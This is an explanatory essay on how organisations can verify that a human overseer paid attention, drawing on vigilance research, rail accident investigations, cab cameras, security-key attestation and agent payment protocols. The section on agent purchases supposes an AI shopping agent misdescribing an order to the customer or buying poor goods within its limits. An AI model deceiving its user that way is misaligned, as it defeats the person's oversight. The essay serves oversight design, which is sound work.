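# How to verify that a human overseer was paying attention

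## What attention is and what could count as proof of it

In human oversight, a person, the overseer, watches an automated system or reviews its outputs and steps in when something is wrong. Railways, hospitals, airports, insurers and software companies rely on it, and some laws require it. It works only if the overseer pays attention. An organisation that has to show this to a regulator or a court often has little more than records such as a login, a signature or a click on "approve". Verifying attention means working out what such records can prove.

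The difficulty predates AI. During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay while radar observers on board watched for German U-boats. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, the observers were extensively trained and obviously motivated, but they missed more and more blips on their screens as the watch went on, and submarines passed below them unnoticed. An accurate log of such a flight would have shown that a qualified man was at the screen for the whole patrol, but not whether he had noticed anything.

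### Five claims that a record may support

A record of oversight can support any of five claims, and each of them can be true while the next is false.

1. Someone was there. A pedal held down or a key pressed is evidence of presence. So is a presence attestation, a record (often with a cryptographic signature) that a person was at a device and performed some act.
2. It was the right person. Colleagues share passwords and badges, so this usually takes a face, voice or fingerprint check, together with a liveness check: a test that the face or finger belongs to a living person there at that moment and is not a copy.
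3. The person was awake and responsive. An answer to an alarm shows this for the moment of the answer.
4. The person attended to this item, meaning that their mind was on the content of this X-ray image, this insurance claim or this block of code.
5. The person could have caught the error. An attentive overseer may still lack the knowledge, the information or the power to do anything.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power is easy to overlook. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an approval step may record only that someone clicked before an action that the click could not change.

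A signed approval can be good evidence that the right person was at the screen but weak evidence that she read what she approved.

### Inferring attention from behaviour

Nobody can observe another person's attention. Investigators infer it from what the person does, and five kinds of evidence turn up again and again.

The simplest evidence is a response to a prompt. It shows that someone is awake, but a person who has pressed the same button many times can press it out of habit, without thinking. Gaze shows where the eyes point, but a person can look at a line of text while thinking about something else. Time spent can rule out reading, as when someone spends two seconds on a ten-page file, but it can't confirm it, because someone who has the file open for ten minutes may be taking a break. Unlike an approval, an override, in which the overseer rejects or changes an output, is informative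 when it comes with a specific reason, because the overseer has to draw that reason from the content. The last kind of evidence is the planted test, a known error secretly added to the normal flow of work, as airports do with images of fake weapons. It measures whether the overseer catches errors, which is what the organisation wants to know.

A stand-in for the overseer, whether a person, object or program, could also produce any of this evidence.

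Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared several of these signals in one experiment. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent while smart glasses tracked their gaze and a watch recorded heart and breathing measures. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not expose. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of these tasks, but 43 of the defects still went unresolved. In 34 of those 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence in the code four or five out of five.

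Time spent distinguished the tasks that ended well from those that ended badly, but gaze and the bodily measures did not do so reliably. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that gap may be the time it takes to repair a defect once found, so it probably overstates how well time indicates attention. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, against 43% for those who missed it, so software that scored people on keyboard activity would have given the better reviewers lower scores.

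The same experiment shows that a person can pay attention and still be unable to catch the error. In five tasks, participants ran a test whose output exposed the defect, but they did not recognise it. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A hit on a planted test shows that the overseer noticed the error, but not how. In 1952 the psychologist Brian Shackel took part in a study in which sleep-deprived people watched a clock-like dial for occasional double steps. His scores never got worse. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, he explained years later that he had paced the room counting clicks instead of watching the dial as the experimenters assumed. He compared his count with the position of the hand and pressed the button within the 15 seconds allowed. Such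 a trick is a problem only in jobs where it doesn't also work on real errors, because the score then doesn't show whether the overseer would catch them.

### Why agreement proves nothing

If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking makes the right decision 99% of the time and agrees with the system 100% of the time. A diligent reviewer of a good system would also have a high agreement rate, so that rate alone can't show whether a reviewer was paying attention.

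The solution is to measure two rates separately: the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Both come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight, where the signal that the overseer must detect is an inaccurate or unfair output.

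The theory runs as follows. Every output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Sound outputs scatter around a low average and wrong ones around a higher average, and the two groups overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold, the criterion, and flags whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

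Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from sound ones. Moving the criterion raises or lowers both rates together but does not change d′. The table applies this to four imaginary reviewers, who each review 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught (of 10) | Sound outputs flagged (of 990) | Override rate | Decisions that were right | d′ |
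| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 99.0% | undefined |
| Examines each item, flags any doubt | 8 | 50 | 5.8% | 94.8% | 2.5 |
| Examines each item, flags only when sure | 5 | 6 | 1.1% | 98.9% | 2.5 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 1 | 99 | 10.0% | 89.2% | 0 |

The reviewer who never looked has the highest share of right decisions. The two who examined each item can tell good from bad equally well and differ only in how readily they object. An organisation's choice between them should depend on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Langer and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity and response bias (the leaning towards or against reporting an error) as separate, and hold that the task, the system and the person can influence each.

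The override rate is no better as a guide, since the random rejecter has the highest. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about correction rates in general, and recommends reading them together with reviews of individual cases. A low rate is just as ambiguous. If a reviewer rejects one output in 1,000, the system may have made one error, which she caught, or 50, of which she missed 49. The approval log doesn't show which happened. Finding out requires independent evidence of how many outputs were wrong, either from a second review of a sample or from planted tests.

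d′ is not a cure-all either. For the reviewer who approves everything it has no value, because z(0) is minus infinity; her record fits a blind reviewer and also a sharp-eyed one who never objects. Researchers usually patch this by replacing a rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind, a rule that Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, also follow. With 10 wrong outputs and 990 sound ones, the patch would give her a d′ of about 1.6, a respectable score for someone who may have been asleep. Small numbers hurt in a more ordinary way too. Eight catches out of ten are statistically compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

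Somebody also has to know which outputs were wrong. For unfair outputs, that can be impossible to settle because fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*).

### Why overseers miss things

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out what was happening to its radar observers. He built a plain white dial on which a pointer moved one step every second and, about a dozen times in half an hour, skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips. In his experiments, published in 1948, detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. This fall in detection as people keep watching for rare events is called the vigilance decrement.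 Later experimenters have found it in a wide range of tasks, often with at least half the loss in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tried remedies, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A 30-minute break restored performance fully, and a telephone message urging participants to try harder improved it sharply. Briefing them to be on high alert at certain moments had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that feedback on performance also helped.

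Psychologists still argue over what declines. Watchers may lose sensitivity, or they may become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal. Many studies from the 1960s and 1970s favoured reluctance, but a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that losses of sensitivity were common. The third possibility, which matters most for verification, is that the watcher stopped paying attention for a while. Someone who looks away or daydreams produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and Klein and Feltmate point out that this pattern is hard to distinguish from lower sensitivity combined with greater reluctance to report. A reanalysis of one large data set found evidence of lapses in attention instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. So even a complete count of hits and false alarms may not show whether an overseer was being careful or wasn't paying attention.

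Overseers can miss errors simply because errors are rare, even without working long hours. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared in laboratory searches and found that people missed a higher share of targets when targets were rarer. Caruso and colleagues note that in later experiments of this type, the change in frequency alone raises miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" but no reliable change in sensitivity. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, which hints at publication bias. The effect was also larger when people got feedback after every trial, so laboratory results may overstate it for workplaces where overseers aren't told how each decision turned out.

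It does occur in workplaces, though. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* (2013), a news report on the study. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

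This makes overseers hard to certify. Experts who catch 88% of bad items in a test where half the items are bad may catch only 70% in live work, where bad items are rarer. Planted tests have to be rare to measure performance in live work, but rare tests take months to produce a usable hit rate. Improving an automated system can also make its overseer worse, because people find a smaller share of errors when there are fewer of them.

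The overseer of an automated system also faces a difficulty that Mackworth's participants did not, because the machine has already given an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can affect someone who is wide awake and looking at the right item, and researchers have measured it in trials with doctors. The EU's AI Act names this bias and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness alone may not help much. Mackworth's participants knew when to be on high alert and it made no difference, although they were watching a dial and had no machine's advice to distrust.

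## Train drivers: pedals, alarms and responses made without awareness

A train under full power with nobody in control can reach a dangerous speed in about a minute, so railways fit cabs with devices that check on the driver. Three generations of these devices are in use.

| Device | What the driver has to do | What happens otherwise | What it is evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dead-man pedal or handle | Keep up a steady pressure | The brakes come on at once | Something is pressing the pedal |
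| Vigilance alarm | Press a button, or release the pedal and press it again, at intervals | A light, then a sound, then the brakes | Someone responded within the last minute or so |
| In-cab camera | Keep their eyes open and on the track | An alarm sounds and the seat may vibrate | The driver's eyes were open and facing roughly the right way |

None of these devices detects whether the driver has taken in the signal ahead. Two accident investigations, one Australian and one English, worked out how a train could keep running while its driver was unconscious or unaware.

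### Waterfall: a pedal that a limp leg could hold down

On 31 January 2003 a commuter train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, accelerated for over a minute and overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The crash killed the driver and six of the 47 passengers. According to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, the driver had very probably become incapacitated, perhaps from heart trouble, while the train was at full power.

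The train, a Tangara, had a dead-man system. The driver had to either hold the power handle twisted or keep a foot pedal in a middle position. Too little or too much pressure on the pedal would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. In theory, a driver who collapsed would either let go or press too heavily, and the train would stop.

Investigators measured the pedal forces on the accident train and on five other Tangara systems. Setting the pedal took 83.8 to 95.6 newtons, but once set, it did not release until the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons. That is the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kg, which a resting leg can supply. The railway had specified a minimum force for setting the pedal but none for releasing it.

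The investigators recruited three police officers of the driver's height and weight to test whether an unconscious man could have held the pedal down. The officers sat in a Tangara simulator and acted out sleep or collapse while two synchronised cameras filmed them. A person weighing more than 110 kg held the pedal in position with the weight of his legs alone when both feet were well forward on it. Someone of the driver's build could do it with one foot and crossed legs, or with a knee or foot caught under the desk or the heater. The twist handle sometimes stayed in position too, but the testers couldn't repeat that reliably. They then reproduced some of the scenarios in an unused cab of a moving train.

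The test used just three people pretending to be unconscious, but it only had to show that an unconscious person's legs could keep the brakes off. The driver weighed about 118 kg, and the investigators concluded that his legs had probably done so.

The railway had known about the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service, an instructor wrote in a memo that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer at first could not reproduce this, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The only documented maintenance test was for an engineer to press the pedal until a light came on. This confirmed that the pedal responded to pressure, but the train's safety depended on what happened when a driver was no longer pressing it deliberately. Nothing in the dead-man system was broken, so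 it also passed its functional tests after the accident.

Some drivers had also defeated the pedal on purpose. In the rear cab of the accident train, investigators found wear marks consistent with someone repeatedly wedging the handle of a signalling flag between the desk and the pedal. They found similar marks in all 29 of the other cars they sampled at random. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought it more likely that drivers had deliberately circumvented the pedal, partly because eight cars also had a gum-like substance in the same place. They found no sign that the driver who died had ever done this.

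All 29 cars in the random sample had such marks, so it is very likely that at least nine in ten cars did. This is much weaker evidence of how many drivers used the trick, since a few people who moved from train to train could have marked a whole fleet over the years. Still, either a peg or an unconscious driver's leg could hold the pedal down in place of an alert driver.

The guard, at the other end of the train, was also a backup and could have applied the emergency brakes, but he did not realise that anything was wrong until the train failed to brake at the usual place. Nobody had trained guards to recognise a speeding train. At least 37% of trains that month had exceeded the limit on the same stretch, so speed alone is unlikely to have alarmed him.

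### Alarms that require a reply

A vigilance alarm removes the pedal's most obvious weakness, because a limp leg or a wooden peg cannot respond to it. After a waiting period, the system turns on a light, then makes a sound, and finally applies the brakes. A response at any stage before the brakes restarts the cycle. Many modern systems are also task-linked, so any use of the power handle, brake or horn counts as a response, and a busy driver seldom hears the alarm.

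Tangaras had no such alarm. The Waterfall train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied, and a study commissioned for the public inquiry concluded that the type of alarm already fitted to another Sydney fleet would have braked the train in time.

The NSW Ministry of Transport nevertheless warned that vigilance control was not "a completely reliable substitute or back-up" for a dead-man system. A driver can collapse just after responding, leaving the train unattended for the rest of the cycle. Only systems that were both task-linked and speed-sensitive could complete a cycle in under 60 seconds, and a train at 117 km/h covers almost two kilometres in a minute. On other stretches of track, a train could overturn sooner than it did at Waterfall.

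A shorter cycle narrows this gap but can distract drivers from the track. In *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, a confidential report that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published in 2024, someone complained that the alarm on a class of long-haul locomotives could come every 25 seconds, and that drivers could miss a signal or a person on the track because they had to look down to tell the vigilance light from other messages flashing on their displays. The operator replied that it had switched to random intervals of up to 65 seconds so that drivers would not acknowledge the alarm by "muscle memory".

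Neither side offered measurements. Random timing should stop a driver from pressing the button to a rhythm without waiting for the alarm, but it does nothing about a driver who waits for the alarm and then presses without thinking.

The complaint also shows a limit of task-linked systems. On a long, quiet run, drivers hardly touch the controls, so the system has to rely almost entirely on the button. Automation will make such runs more common. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) found, in a desk study of Swedish railways, that drivers of more automated trains become supervisors and are more exposed to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill.

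### Loversall Carr: the right reply from an unaware driver

At 06:21 on 5 July 2022 a freight train passed a red signal at Loversall Carr Junction, near Doncaster in England, and ran into the back of a stationary freight train at 28 mph. Neither driver was seriously injured, but the line stayed closed for 26 days. The details come from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Collision between two freight trains at Loversall Carr Junction, Doncaster* (2023).

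The moving train had a dead-man pedal with a vigilance alarm, which required the driver to release the pedal and press it again at set intervals. It also had the Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab before any signal that is not green. The driver must press a button within 2.5 seconds or the emergency brakes come on. On the approach to the junction, the driver pressed the button within this limit four times.

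| Signal | What it showed | Time to reply | State of the driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D187 | Two flashing yellows: the train will leave the main line | 0.3 seconds | Aware |
| D189 | One flashing yellow: the same, closer to the junction | 1.2 seconds | Aware |
| D191 | Steady yellow: prepare to stop at the next signal | 1.1 seconds | Aware, but lost awareness soon afterwards |
| D197 | Red | 0.5 seconds | Probably unaware |

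The driver remembered cancelling the warning for D191 and seeing its yellow light, then nothing until the red signal and the tail light of the other train came into view. The 0.5-second reply therefore came during the lapse or at the very end of it. It was still faster than two of the three replies the driver made while aware, so response speed would not have revealed the lapse.

The investigators consider that this reply "may have been an automatic response", but the driver may already have been regaining attention. The horn sounded at about the point where the red signal came into view, and the driver braked hard about a second later. The evidence that the driver's attention had lapsed is stronger. The company's rule limited trains to 10 mph at the warning point for a red signal, and this train was doing 54 mph, about as fast as earlier trains that had approached the same signal when it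 was not red. In the five days before the accident, no train taking this route had met a red signal there, and the driver could not recall ever having to stop at it.

Psychologists would call the button press a habituated response, an action repeated so often that a person does it without thinking. The warning system encourages this because the horn and the button are the same for a yellow signal, a red signal and some changes of speed limit. A driver can therefore respond correctly every time without knowing which lies ahead. This driver had qualified in 1988 and knew the route well. Practice makes the response faster, so a fast response is evidence of practice at least as much as of attention.

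Drivers can also perform more complicated actions without awareness. During the lapse, the driver moved the brake controller, and a task-linked vigilance system would have counted each movement as a sign that the driver was active. The driver also kept working the vigilance pedal. The locomotive's recorder does not log use of the pedal, but it does log any braking that the pedal triggers, and there was none.

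To explain how this is possible, the investigators cite a 2014 study by Kouider and colleagues, *Inducing Task-Relevant Responses to Speech in the Sleeping Brain*, which found that people without awareness can "covertly prepare for appropriate motor responses". Because this finding is about preparing a movement rather than making one, it makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

Distraction can also cause drivers to respond without awareness. In March 2021, a passenger train hit the buffers at Kirkby, in north-west England, at about 29 mph. Its driver was awake but distracted by a mobile phone and a falling bag, and kept operating the warning system's controls and the vigilance pedal. In earlier investigations, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch had also found drivers cancelling warnings that no longer drew their attention back to the track.

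Asking drivers whether they were fit to work had not helped either. The driver at Loversall Carr later recalled feeling very alert when signing on at 20:09, but needing to make an effort to stay awake by 05:00. By the time of the collision, the driver had been awake for over 21 hours. Doctors afterwards diagnosed severe sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The driver had never reported being tired, partly to avoid causing cancellations and leaving colleagues to cover the work.

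The failure to slow down exposed the lapse because the need to slow depended on the colour of the signal, while the need to press the button did not. A check based on this would compare what the driver does with what each signal requires. It would reveal little at signals that are almost always clear, because attentive and inattentive drivers behave alike there.

### Cameras in the cab

In November 2016 a tram overturned at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, killing seven people. Investigators thought the driver might have had a microsleep, a few seconds of sleep that a person may not notice. *Train Driver alertness monitoring devices* (2024), a circular from RMT, a union that represents drivers, reports that prosecutors later alleged the same but the court found the driver not guilty. The investigators said that devices relying on pressure on the controls "do not necessarily detect an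 inattentive driver", and recommended research into systems that could.

By then, Croydon's trams had a camera system called Guardian, made by Seeing Machines. It tracks the driver's eyes and face, and if the driver seems drowsy or distracted, it sounds an alarm and vibrates the seat. In July 2017, TfL, London's transport authority, chose it over a device that prompted drivers at regular intervals, because the camera monitors them constantly and sounds an alarm only when needed. An alarm that seldom sounds is also less likely to produce a habituated response, though TfL did not base its decision on that.

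The camera does not operate the brakes, for two reasons given by Stewart (2020) in a letter for the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator. Guardian lacked the safety rating needed to certify it as part of a braking system. It also could not distinguish a distracted driver from one with good reason to look to the side for some time, as tram drivers in city streets have to do. Croydon therefore left emergency braking to trackside beacons at 13 high-risk places, which stop any tram that is going too fast, regardless of the driver's state.

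The reported results are good but hard to interpret. The tram operator told the regulator that the system recorded 382 fatigue events between April 2018 and February 2019 and 167 between April 2019 and January 2020. The second period was a month shorter, so the monthly rate fell by about half. *Exploring the effectiveness of driver attention and alertness monitoring devices* (Leach, 2024) reported 75% fewer fatigue events, 30% fewer distraction events and a 300% rise in incident reporting by drivers. The manufacturer, Seeing Machines, claims an 86% reduction in fatigue-related incidents (*Case study Croydon Trams 2026*, 2026).

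There was no comparison group. Between the two periods it compared, the operator also introduced new work schedules based on the camera data, and these may have helped more than the alarm. The camera meant to reduce the events also counted them, so any lapses it missed would have made the figures look better. Hazard braking due to driver error, which was measured separately, fell by 52%. That is better evidence of safer driving, although Croydon had also introduced speed warnings and new signs.

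The British rail industry wanted evidence from mainline trains. Its safety and standards body, RSSB, reviewed 61 devices and drew up 10 high-level requirements for a rail version, broken down into 108 detailed ones. Leach, RSSB's head of human factors, reported that cameras suited trains best because they were the least intrusive type of device and were supported by evidence. RSSB then planned a 12-month trial with three train companies. In the first month the cameras would record without sounding alarms, to measure how often drivers lost attention unaided. Surveys before and after the trial would ask drivers about fatigue reporting and safety culture. The month without alarms gives the trial a baseline that the Croydon figures lack, although it can't separate the effect of the alarm from that of other changes over the year.

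The trial has been slow. RMT's *Train Driver in Cab Attention & Alertness Monitoring Device* (2025) reported that the organisers paused it after false readings, then restarted it more gradually on LNER, c2c and DB Cargo trains. According to RMT, by November 2025 DB Cargo was struggling to get some drivers to cooperate, and LNER had trouble finding a place in the cab where the equipment worked. Leach's undated article on RSSB's website, *High-tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers*, said the trial was in its "early days" and gave no results.

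*Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes an American experiment that shows why the camera's position matters. Nine passenger-train drivers made a deliberately dull night run in a full-size simulator, lasting about two hours in each direction. A single camera filmed all nine, and five also wore eye-tracking glasses. The camera recorded eye closures of more than five seconds in eight drivers, and a total of five closures of more than ten seconds.

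But the drivers rarely stayed in their seats for the whole run. They stood up and moved around, especially when they were getting tired and trying to stay awake, so the camera was most likely to lose their faces when the data mattered most. One gap lasted more than four minutes. During such a gap, the system alone could not distinguish between a driver who was moving around the cab, one who had left it and one who had collapsed out of view. The glasses once falsely registered an eye closure of more than three minutes, probably because they had slipped. Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system was ready for real cabs, though they thought several cameras might solve the movement problem.

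Even a perfect camera would show only whether the driver's eyes were open and where they were pointed. If the Loversall Carr driver's eyes were open during the lapse, a camera might not have detected it.

### Drivers' objections to being filmed

Drivers worry about what else a company might do with the recordings. In July 2024, RMT demanded clear, agreed policies to stop employers using cab cameras for discipline or surveillance. The drivers in the American experiment found the camera unobtrusive, but Dunn and colleagues note that users may fear reprisals if it records them doing something prohibited. Drivers who expect punishment have a reason to avoid the camera and keep quiet about being tired, which could make the evidence less reliable.

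RSSB told RMT that it would shut the system down after the trial and that nobody would use it "without industry agreement", but the union's general secretary still expected the equipment to end up in every cab whatever the trial found. The regulator replied that the cameras would benefit drivers and offered to share its principles for their use. Seeing Machines, which makes Guardian, reports that the system's data led to the early discovery of sleep apnoea and diabetes in some Croydon drivers, who now regard it as a wellbeing tool. An earlier diagnosis could have helped the driver at Loversall Carr.

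The union's other objection would apply even if companies kept their promises about privacy. RMT argues that health and safety law puts engineering controls, such as automatic speed reduction, above warnings to the worker, and that an alarm for sleepy drivers is only a warning. It also fears that companies with cameras would lose interest in the causes of fatigue, such as long shifts. RSSB replies that the data would help to identify those causes, and the changes to work schedules in Croydon support that claim.

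The accidents support the union's position on engineering controls. A system that enforced the speed limit at Waterfall would have slowed the train whether or not the driver was conscious. The red signal at Loversall Carr lacked the equipment, common elsewhere on the British network, that automatically brakes a train if it passes a signal at red.

But such systems take a long time to install. *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020), from Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, forecast that automatic protection for the Tangara fleet would be complete in September 2022, more than 19 years after the accident. The systems also cover only the dangers that engineers have planned for. A speed beacon in Croydon can stop a tram from overturning on a bend, but the driver still has to notice a pedestrian who steps onto the track.

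## Security keys and face checks: proving that a person was there

A vigilance alarm in a train cab can show that someone pressed a button, but not who it was or what they thought they were responding to. Office systems can provide better evidence of both. When an employee approves a payment or an action proposed by an AI agent, a security key or phone can sign the approval, and a face check can add evidence that the right person was there. The resulting presence attestation is very hard to forge, but how much it proves depends on exactly what the device signs.

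### One approval, step by step

Suppose Anna, an accounts manager, has to approve a €40,000 payment that an AI agent has prepared. Her company's website asks her to confirm it with a security key, a small device that plugs into her computer, or with a passkey, which does the same job from her phone or laptop. Both follow WebAuthn, a standard set out in *Web Authentication* (2026) by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

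When Anna registered her device, it created two matching keys. The private key signs approvals, and the website never sees it. The company's server holds the public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. An approval takes six steps.

1. The server sends a challenge, a long random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the website's address and computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes.
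3. The device asks Anna to touch it. It may also ask for a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan.
4. The device records the outcome in two flags. "User present" (UP) means that someone touched it. "User verified" (UV) means that someone also passed the PIN or biometric check.
5. The device signs the flags together with the browser's hash, a hash of the website's domain name and a counter that normally goes up with each use.
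6. The server checks the result.

In symbols, with ‖ meaning "joined end to end":

signature = Sign(private key, domain hash ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ browser's hash)

| What the server checks | What a pass rules out |
| --- | --- |
| The challenge is the one it just sent | Someone reusing an old approval |
| The website address is its own | A fake website passing on Anna's response |
| The UP flag is on | An honest device signing without a touch |
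| The UV flag is on, if the server required it | Someone who found the key but doesn't know the PIN |
| The signature fits Anna's public key | A different key, or altered data |

The UP flag is evidence that someone was there. Evidence of who it was comes from the UV flag, but that check is optional. By default, a website asks the device to verify the user if it can, and accepts the approval even if it can't. A company that wants to know who approved a payment therefore has to require the UV flag. Even then, several people may know the same PIN or have stored their fingerprints on one device, and W3C warns that the "same user" may not always be the same natural person.

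Both flags are also only the device's own report. WebAuthn allows software-only authenticators, and a malicious program could set the UP flag without any touch. The server has no proof of what kind of device it is dealing with unless it gets an attestation, a signed statement at registration that identifies the device's make and model. A company that uses attestation to accept only models it trusts has good reason to believe that a finger touched a sensor.

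The signature also can't show that Anna read anything. W3C defines user consent as agreement that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", and describes the signature as the device's assertion that the user has consented to a specific transaction. But the device detects only a touch, which it treats as consent.

### Binding the approval to its content

So far Anna's device has signed a random number and a web address, but not the amount of €40,000. The server has a record of which payment it linked to the challenge, but that record can't prove what was on Anna's screen. If an attacker had planted a script in the web page, she could have seen a request for €400 while the server was requesting approval for €40,000.

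A bank could put the amount and the payee into the challenge, but the browser would not show the customer what the challenge contained. Under W3C's draft standard *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), the browser itself shows the payee and the amount in what engineers call a trusted display, which scripts on the web page can't bypass. The browser also adds both to the data that the device signs, so the bank can check that the customer's browser showed the same payment that the bank is about to make. This protects against a malicious website, but not against malware that has taken over the browser.

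In the EU, payment companies have to link approvals to content by law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls this dynamic linking. When a customer makes an online payment that requires strong authentication, the company must

- make the payer aware of the amount and the payee,
- generate an authentication code specific to that amount and payee,
- accept the code only for that amount and payee, and
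- ensure that any change to either one invalidates the code.

An auditor can test the last three duties by changing the amount and seeing whether the code still works. The first can't be tested this way because it concerns what the payer knows. A bank can prove that it displayed the amount, but a customer who pressed "confirm" while looking at something else was not aware of it in any ordinary sense.

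Batch payments, such as a monthly payroll, make the difference clear. The regulation requires a code specific to the total and to the specified payees. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), asks whether the payer needs to know of every payee in the batch. Another questioner told the EBA that a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. A bank can compute one code from a file of any size, which links the code to everything in the file, but hardly anyone will read thousands of account numbers before signing.

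The EU is replacing its payment rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament has not yet voted on that text, so the 2018 rule still applies.

### Purchases with the human present or absent

A trusted display matters even more when an AI agent does the shopping, because the agent that fills the basket could also misdescribe it to the customer. The current version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker. The protocol, which originated at Google, requires the agent to send the order to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. The trusted surface shows the order to the customer and obtains a signature. The signed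 documents, called mandates, cover the basket and the payment separately.

In AP2, the customer either is present to see and approve the finished order, or approves limits in advance and can be absent for the purchase. The limits might be one pair of running shoes in a given size for at most €120. In AP2's worked example of an absent purchase, the customer leaves the session after approving the limits, and the agent fills the basket and completes the purchase. The agent signs the final order with its own key, and the merchant and the payment companies check that the order is within the limits.

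This distinction lets anyone who later judges the evidence tell an order signed by the agent from one that a person looked at. An agent-signed order shows that a person approved some limits and that the agent kept to them. That may be better oversight than a glance at every order, if the limits are good. But an agent could stay within the limits and still spend €119 on poor shoes before any human saw the order.

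For purchases with the human present, AP2's mandates are evidence of what the trusted surface displayed. AP2 overstates this when it provides that, once all the checks have passed, the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". Merchants may also accept a signature because it comes from an agent provider on a trusted list, instead of checking a credential that belongs to the customer. The evidence that the customer approved anything is then only as reliable as the provider's own procedures.

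### Face checks and their two error rates

People can share a PIN, so an organisation that needs to know who approved something may ask for a face scan. Matching software compares the face with a stored picture to check whether both show the same person, and a separate liveness check looks for copies, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask.

Liveness checks can be passive or active. A passive check requires no action from the person. It analyses an ordinary picture or short video for signs of a copy, such as paper texture or the glow of a screen. An active check asks for a response, such as turning the head, or shines changing colours on the face and looks for the reflection. An unpredictable instruction serves the same purpose as the random challenge in WebAuthn, because an old recording won't contain the right response.

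The international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, uses two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of copies that the check accepts as live. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people that it rejects as copies. As with the human reviewers in signal detection theory, a stricter threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so customers learn very little from a supplier that advertises only one. Testers also have to calculate the APCER separately for each type of copy, because an overall rate can hide a failure against one type. For example, a check that rejects all 90 photographs in a test but accepts all 10 masks has an overall error rate of only 10%.

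*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets limits for organisations that check people's identities before giving them an account. It uses a third rate, the share of impostor attacks that get through the whole system, including matching. When an organisation collects faces or other biometrics remotely, this rate must be below 7% in tests that follow the ISO standard. For matching alone, the software may accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. Independent laboratories must test the software periodically, and the organisation must publish the results. No demographic group may have error rates more than 25% worse than those for the population as a whole.

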